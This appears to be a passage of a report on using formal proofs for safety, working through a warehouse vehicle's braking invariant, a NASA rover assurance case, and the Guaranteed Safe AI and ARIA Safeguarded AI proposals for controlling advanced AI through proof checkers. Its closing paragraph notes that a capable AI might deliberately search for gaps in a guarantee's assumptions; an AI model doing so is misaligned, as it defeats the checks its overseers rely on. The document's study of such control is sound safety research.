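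But this works only for a specification that requires too much or lacks an assumption. To check whether a specification requires too little, a team could ask an agent for a program that meets it but behaves as badly as possible, like the sorting function that returns an empty list. None of these studies tested whether this helps beginners, but they would only need to recognise that the program isn't what they wanted, without having to understand the proof.

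## Which safety properties of a component can be stated and proved

Cheap proofs help a company only if the statements it proves relate to the accidents it wants to prevent. Because a proof concerns variables in a model or a program, connecting it to accidents involving people and machines takes several steps, and nearly every step adds an assumption.

### From an injured person to a program variable

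Suppose a driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. The hazard is that the moving vehicle hits a person, so the requirement is that it can always stop before it reaches anyone. This requirement doesn't cover a person walking into a parked vehicle or being hit by a falling pallet, so the company needs other measures for those accidents.

Whether the vehicle stops in time depends on its top speed v, its weakest braking b, the longest delay t between a distance reading and the moment the brakes act, and the highest speed w at which a person might approach. The delay has to include the wait for the next reading, because a person may come too close just after the last one. The vehicle needs at most t + v/b seconds to stop, so the distance to the person must be more than

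```
v·t  +  v²/(2b)  +  w·(t + v/b)
```

The first two terms are the vehicle's path and the last is the person's. With a speed of 1.5 metres per second, braking of 1 metre per second squared, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, this gives

```
0.45  +  1.125  +  2.88   =   4.455 metres
```

Almost two thirds of the distance is due to the person's walking.

The software doesn't know the true distance. It has a variable, dist, which holds the distance in millimetres that a laser scanner reports. If the scanner is never wrong by more than 10 centimetres, the limit becomes 4.555 metres, which an engineer might round up to 4.6. The requirement on the software is to allow driving only above that limit, and the invariant over its variables is

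```
drive = TRUE   ⇒   dist ≥ 4600
```

A newcomer could write this line, and a verifier could probably prove it for a small controller in seconds. The work is in the assumptions:

| Assumption | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Other measures cover parked vehicles and falling loads | a safety engineer and the warehouse operator |
| The vehicle never exceeds its top speed and always brakes at least this hard | test engineers, with a full load on the worst floor |
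| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second or steps out from behind a shelf too close to the vehicle | the operator, by watching the site, but never with certainty |
| The scanner detects every person and is at most 10 centimetres off | the manufacturer and test engineers |
| The brakes act within 0.3 seconds | software engineers and brake testers |
| dist holds the latest reading in millimetres, and no other program can release the brakes | a programmer who reviews the surrounding code |

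Proof can cover two parts of this chain. A verifier can show that the program respects the invariant, and a proof assistant can show that the invariant and the assumptions together imply that the vehicle stops in time, as the Bremen group did for its braking zone. Neither proof shows that the assumptions are true. If a wet floor halves the braking, the vehicle needs almost 8 metres to stop, but both proofs still succeed.

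A manager will want to change the third assumption, because a vehicle that stops whenever somebody is within 4.6 metres may hardly get through a busy aisle. If the engineer assumes that people stand still, w becomes 0, the limit falls to about 1.7 metres, and every proof still succeeds. This assumption isn't necessarily careless, since the Bremen function, which passed certification, also covers only stationary obstacles. But the tools can't determine whether it suits the warehouse, so a person has to decide.

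### Joining proofs to tests

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It starts with a claim such as "the vehicle doesn't strike people" and divides it into smaller claims until there is direct evidence for each one. The evidence can be a proof, a brake test, a code review or the accident records of similar vehicles. In the warehouse, each row of the table would become a claim with its own evidence.

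In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues built such a case for an inspection rover. The rover is a design study by researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and two universities, not part of a real mission. It explores an indoor grid, visits places that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and returns to a charger when necessary.

The group listed 25 hazards. From the two most general ones, losing the rover and finishing the inspection too early, they derived three requirements: the rover must not run out of battery, must not collide with an obstacle, and must visit every hot spot it can reach. Together with the more detailed requirements for single components, this made 28. They wrote them in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into temporal logic. One requirement concerns a flag, recharge, that tells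 the rover to go to the charger. Simplified, the formula is

```
always( recharge has just become true  ⇒  goal = charger )
```

The group's ordinary English version requires the charger to be the next destination "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". The formula applies only to the step in which the flag becomes true, although many readers would take the English to cover the whole time it stays true. A rover could therefore choose the charger for one step and then turn back to a hot spot with the flag still on. The group's component keeps the charger as its goal, but a replacement that met the requirement might not. FRET gives an explanation and a diagram for each formula to help engineers notice such differences.

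The battery requirement was the easiest to prove. A model checker derived it from the contracts of two components in less than 20 seconds. It could also prove that the rover visits every hot spot, but only for particular grids. A 3-by-3 grid took minutes, a 4-by-4 grid took hours, and proofs for larger grids had not finished after several days.

The group could not prove the collision requirement for the whole system, because they had no model of the vision component. In Event-B they proved a narrower property of the planner, for a grid of any size:

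```
for all p, x:    p ∈ PlanSet  ∧  x ∈ p    ⇒    x ∉ Obs
```

Here p is a planned route, x is a cell on it, and Obs is the set of cells with known obstacles. If the vision component misses a box, the box isn't in Obs, and the rover may drive into it on a route that the proof covers. The rover's estimate of its own position also needed a physical test, and Bourbouh and colleagues write that everything depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

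In the assurance case, the battery claim rests on four others: the formula means the same as the English requirement, the tools are trustworthy, the different models describe the same design, and the result is valid for that design. The proof took 20 seconds, but people still had to review the first of these claims and parts of the third. The case also covers the possibility that the assumption about battery consumption is wrong. If the rover uses more charge than expected, it gives up its task and returns to the charger.

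Four experts did this work, and combining their results took close cooperation and a lot of improvisation. The work is therefore evidence that an assurance case can combine several formal tools, but not that an ordinary team could do the same. The assurance case was also only an interim version, because nobody had implemented the complete rover.

Claims that rest on tests can need more data than a small team can collect. Suppose the warehouse company wants to be 95 percent sure that its scanner misses fewer than one person in 10,000. Even if the scanner misses nobody during the trials, the number of trials must be at least

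```
ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999)   ≈   30,000
```

The trials must also resemble real warehouse conditions, including dust, dark clothing and people crouching beside shelves. The safety argument for this vehicle is probably much weaker for the scanner than for the program.

### Which properties are easy to state

The invariant for the warehouse vehicle is short because somebody had already reduced the problem to one distance. Other properties need either less preparation or much more. The table begins with the easiest to state.

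| Property | What someone has to write | Proved example | Main assumptions of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run-time errors | almost nothing, because the tool generates the statements | the core of Tokeneer, the access control system | the compiler and processor follow the rules of the language |
| Isolation of memory and access | who may read or change what | seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another | no device overwrites the kernel, and timing reveals nothing |
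| Interlocks and limits | a condition on a few variables | the inspection rover doesn't run out of battery | moves use no more charge than expected |
| Timing | a deadline and a model of time | the inspection rover chooses the charger in the step in which the flag changes | its navigation and battery components run at similar rates |
| Continuous quantities | formulas for movement and measurement | the Bremen vehicle stays inside its braking zone | the brakes work as measured, and rounding errors do no harm |
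| Learned components | no agreed statement exists | only properties of the software around them, such as a planner that avoids known obstacles | the component reports every obstacle |

The properties at the top of the table aren't always the easiest to prove, as the years of work on seL4 show. They are also the least directly related to accidents, since a program with no run-time errors can still drive a vehicle into a person. But the other proofs depend on them. The warehouse vehicle's invariant can't be relied on if a faulty program elsewhere on the same computer can overwrite dist. A proof of isolation would be good evidence for the assumption that this can't happen.

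Timing is harder than it looks in the example. The rover's requirement is stated in steps of a model, not seconds. To translate those steps into 0.3 seconds, someone has to determine the longest a step can take on the actual processor.

Learned components, such as a neural network that recognises people in camera images, are difficult for a different reason. The network should report a person whenever there is one in the image, but stating this formally would require a formula that determines from the pixel values whether the image contains a person. Anyone who had such a formula could use it instead of the network.

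Engineers can still prove limits on what a small network calculates. For example, if one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, then

```
0.6   ≤   2·x₁ − x₂   ≤   1.1
```

Repeating this calculation through all the layers shows how much the output can change when the inputs change slightly. This may show that a little noise in the image doesn't change the network's answer, but not that the answer was right.

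*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends stating the safety property for the whole system instead of the component. An engineer can specify how far a car must stay from a pedestrian, even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a proof about the whole system needs an assumption about how often the network that detects pedestrians misses one.

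If the learned component only steers, a backup controller helps more. A small program predicts where the vehicle will be two steps later and checks whether a simple braking controller could still stop it safely from there. If not, the braking controller takes over immediately. The engineers have to prove properties of the prediction and the braking, but not of the steering network. The prediction and the braking still depend on knowing where the people are, and if that information comes from another network, the proof does not cover that network.

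### Proposals to rest AI safety on proof

Some researchers want to use the same approach to control AI systems far more capable than a warehouse vehicle. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that it is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence. People would formally model physical, digital and social systems and define what must not happen in them. An AI system that nobody understands would then have to prove that each action it recommends is safe. A small, simple program would check each proof before the action is carried out and block any action without a valid one.

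Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, turned this idea into a three-part framework. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. For the warehouse vehicle, the formulas for braking and walking are the world model, "the moving vehicle strikes nobody" is the specification, and the proof tools are the verifier.

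The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be weak or strong. A world model may be a neural network that simulates the world, a set of formulas that experts have checked, or at best an abstraction with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. A specification may be an instruction in English that another AI interprets, a handwritten formula for one limited property, or in theory a complete account of what people want. A verifier may produce anything from informal tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. The framework also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

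The three parts fail in different ways, and cheap proofs improve only the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues include a formula for the effect of an unreliable world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

A vehicle that takes ten readings per second goes through 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 75 percent chance of a shift without a violation, however good the proof is. If ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed chance is 99.97 percent. The group therefore suggests approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass a new check or shut down.

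They consider safety specifications routine for controllers in robots and drones, but ask how anybody would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure that normally matches people's judgement may stop doing so once a capable AI tries to satisfy the measure.

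### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The strongest objections concern the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) answers two critics, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann is one of the framework's 17 authors and has since become director of a programme that funds this kind of work.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has symbols that describe people, viruses or societies accurately enough. Even with perfect laws, a prediction would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. One of his examples is a DNA-making machine with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting whether a new virus makes people ill would require simulating an entire human body in detail. Hatfield-Dodds is just as dismissive of such proposals in his talk *Formal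 Verification is Overrated*, and says they would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that could happen. The warehouse formula already works this way, since it allows for every path a person could walk at up to 1.6 metres per second instead of predicting which one they will take. For the virus, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone, and no one needs to simulate a body. She admits that this test would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

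Hatfield-Dodds doubts that models of this kind can be both safe and useful. For example, if the model had to cover a person sprinting at 8 metres per second, the warehouse vehicle would have to stop for anybody within about 16 metres. The formula would be correct, but in many warehouses the vehicle would never move. A lower assumed speed may be acceptable for a vehicle, but nobody seems to know what the equivalent number would measure for human psychology.

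Omohundro answers the DNA objection differently in a comment on Ammann's article. He writes that the machine would only need to refuse every sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is a good answer because it replaces a property nobody can state with a simple interlock. But it also concedes much of Dickson's point, since the proof would show that a sequence is on the list, and biologists would still have to decide without a proof which sequences are harmless.

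Dickson and the proponents also disagree about whether the proposals promise a failure rate of zero in the physical world. Dickson understood that they did, but Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the same programme as Ammann, objects that the framework requires only a measurable limit on the probability of harm. Martínez Suñé is right about the 2024 paper, but Dickson's reading is understandable because the 2023 paper describes the only path that guarantees control.

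Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. The table for the warehouse shows why this helps, although a written assumption can still be false. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. But an AI that predicts the world well may not be able to give people a model they can check.

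Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids, supply chains and critical software, but accepts that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that its supporters call it feasible with narrow, well-understood systems in mind, but call it necessary because of the dangers of advanced AI in general. He attended the workshop where the framework began, and the group offered to make him a co-author, but in his comment he calls the approach "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and projects to test the approach were only beginning.

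### What the British programme has tried

Most of the public money for testing these ideas seems to come from Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical fields (University of Oxford, 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

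The programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems for this kind of work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team because ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The agency later dropped a planned call for further projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, but allowed existing projects to finish.

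*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's revised plan, gives another reason for the change. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a checker of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro describe, but timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from AI training to tools for modelling and proof, and is due to end in 2027.

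According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The call for proposals, announced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offers each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, far more than the six person-months in an ordinary company's budget. Among the physical applications, a team working on medicine supplies has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply chains, but ARIA doesn't yet report a guarantee for a running supply chain.

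The programme stopped most of its work on proofs about the physical world before that work could fail, so its move to software doesn't show that such proofs are impossible. But it moved to the area where the world model is simplest. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the processor and of what an attacker can do, but not of wet floors or people. Even there, Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people will have to check both carefully. She also considers it an unsolved problem to show buyers that a proof belongs to the product in front of them and not to another version.

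### Which of these premises a small team can test

The warehouse example shares several premises with these proposals, so work with ordinary engineers can test them. One is that people can write a specification that means what they intend, and that others can find its mistakes. The tests with temporal logic are direct evidence that this can't be taken for granted. Another is that AI lets people who couldn't write proofs themselves produce them with little effort. The kernel project at MIT supports this only for specialists, but a company could test it with its own engineers in a few weeks.

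A small team can also test whether a machine with a cautious world model is still useful. It could run the warehouse vehicle with different values of w and count how often the vehicle stops unnecessarily and how often people move faster than the model allows. A good result would support Ammann's claim for machines of this kind, but would not be evidence about viruses or human psychology.

Such teams can't establish the premise that matters most for advanced AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want a guarantee that holds even if the AI is looking for a way around it. The warehouse controller doesn't look for people the scanner can't detect, so it will run into a gap in the assumptions only by accident. A much more capable system might search for such gaps on purpose, and thousands of safe hours with ordinary controllers wouldn't show how many it would find.
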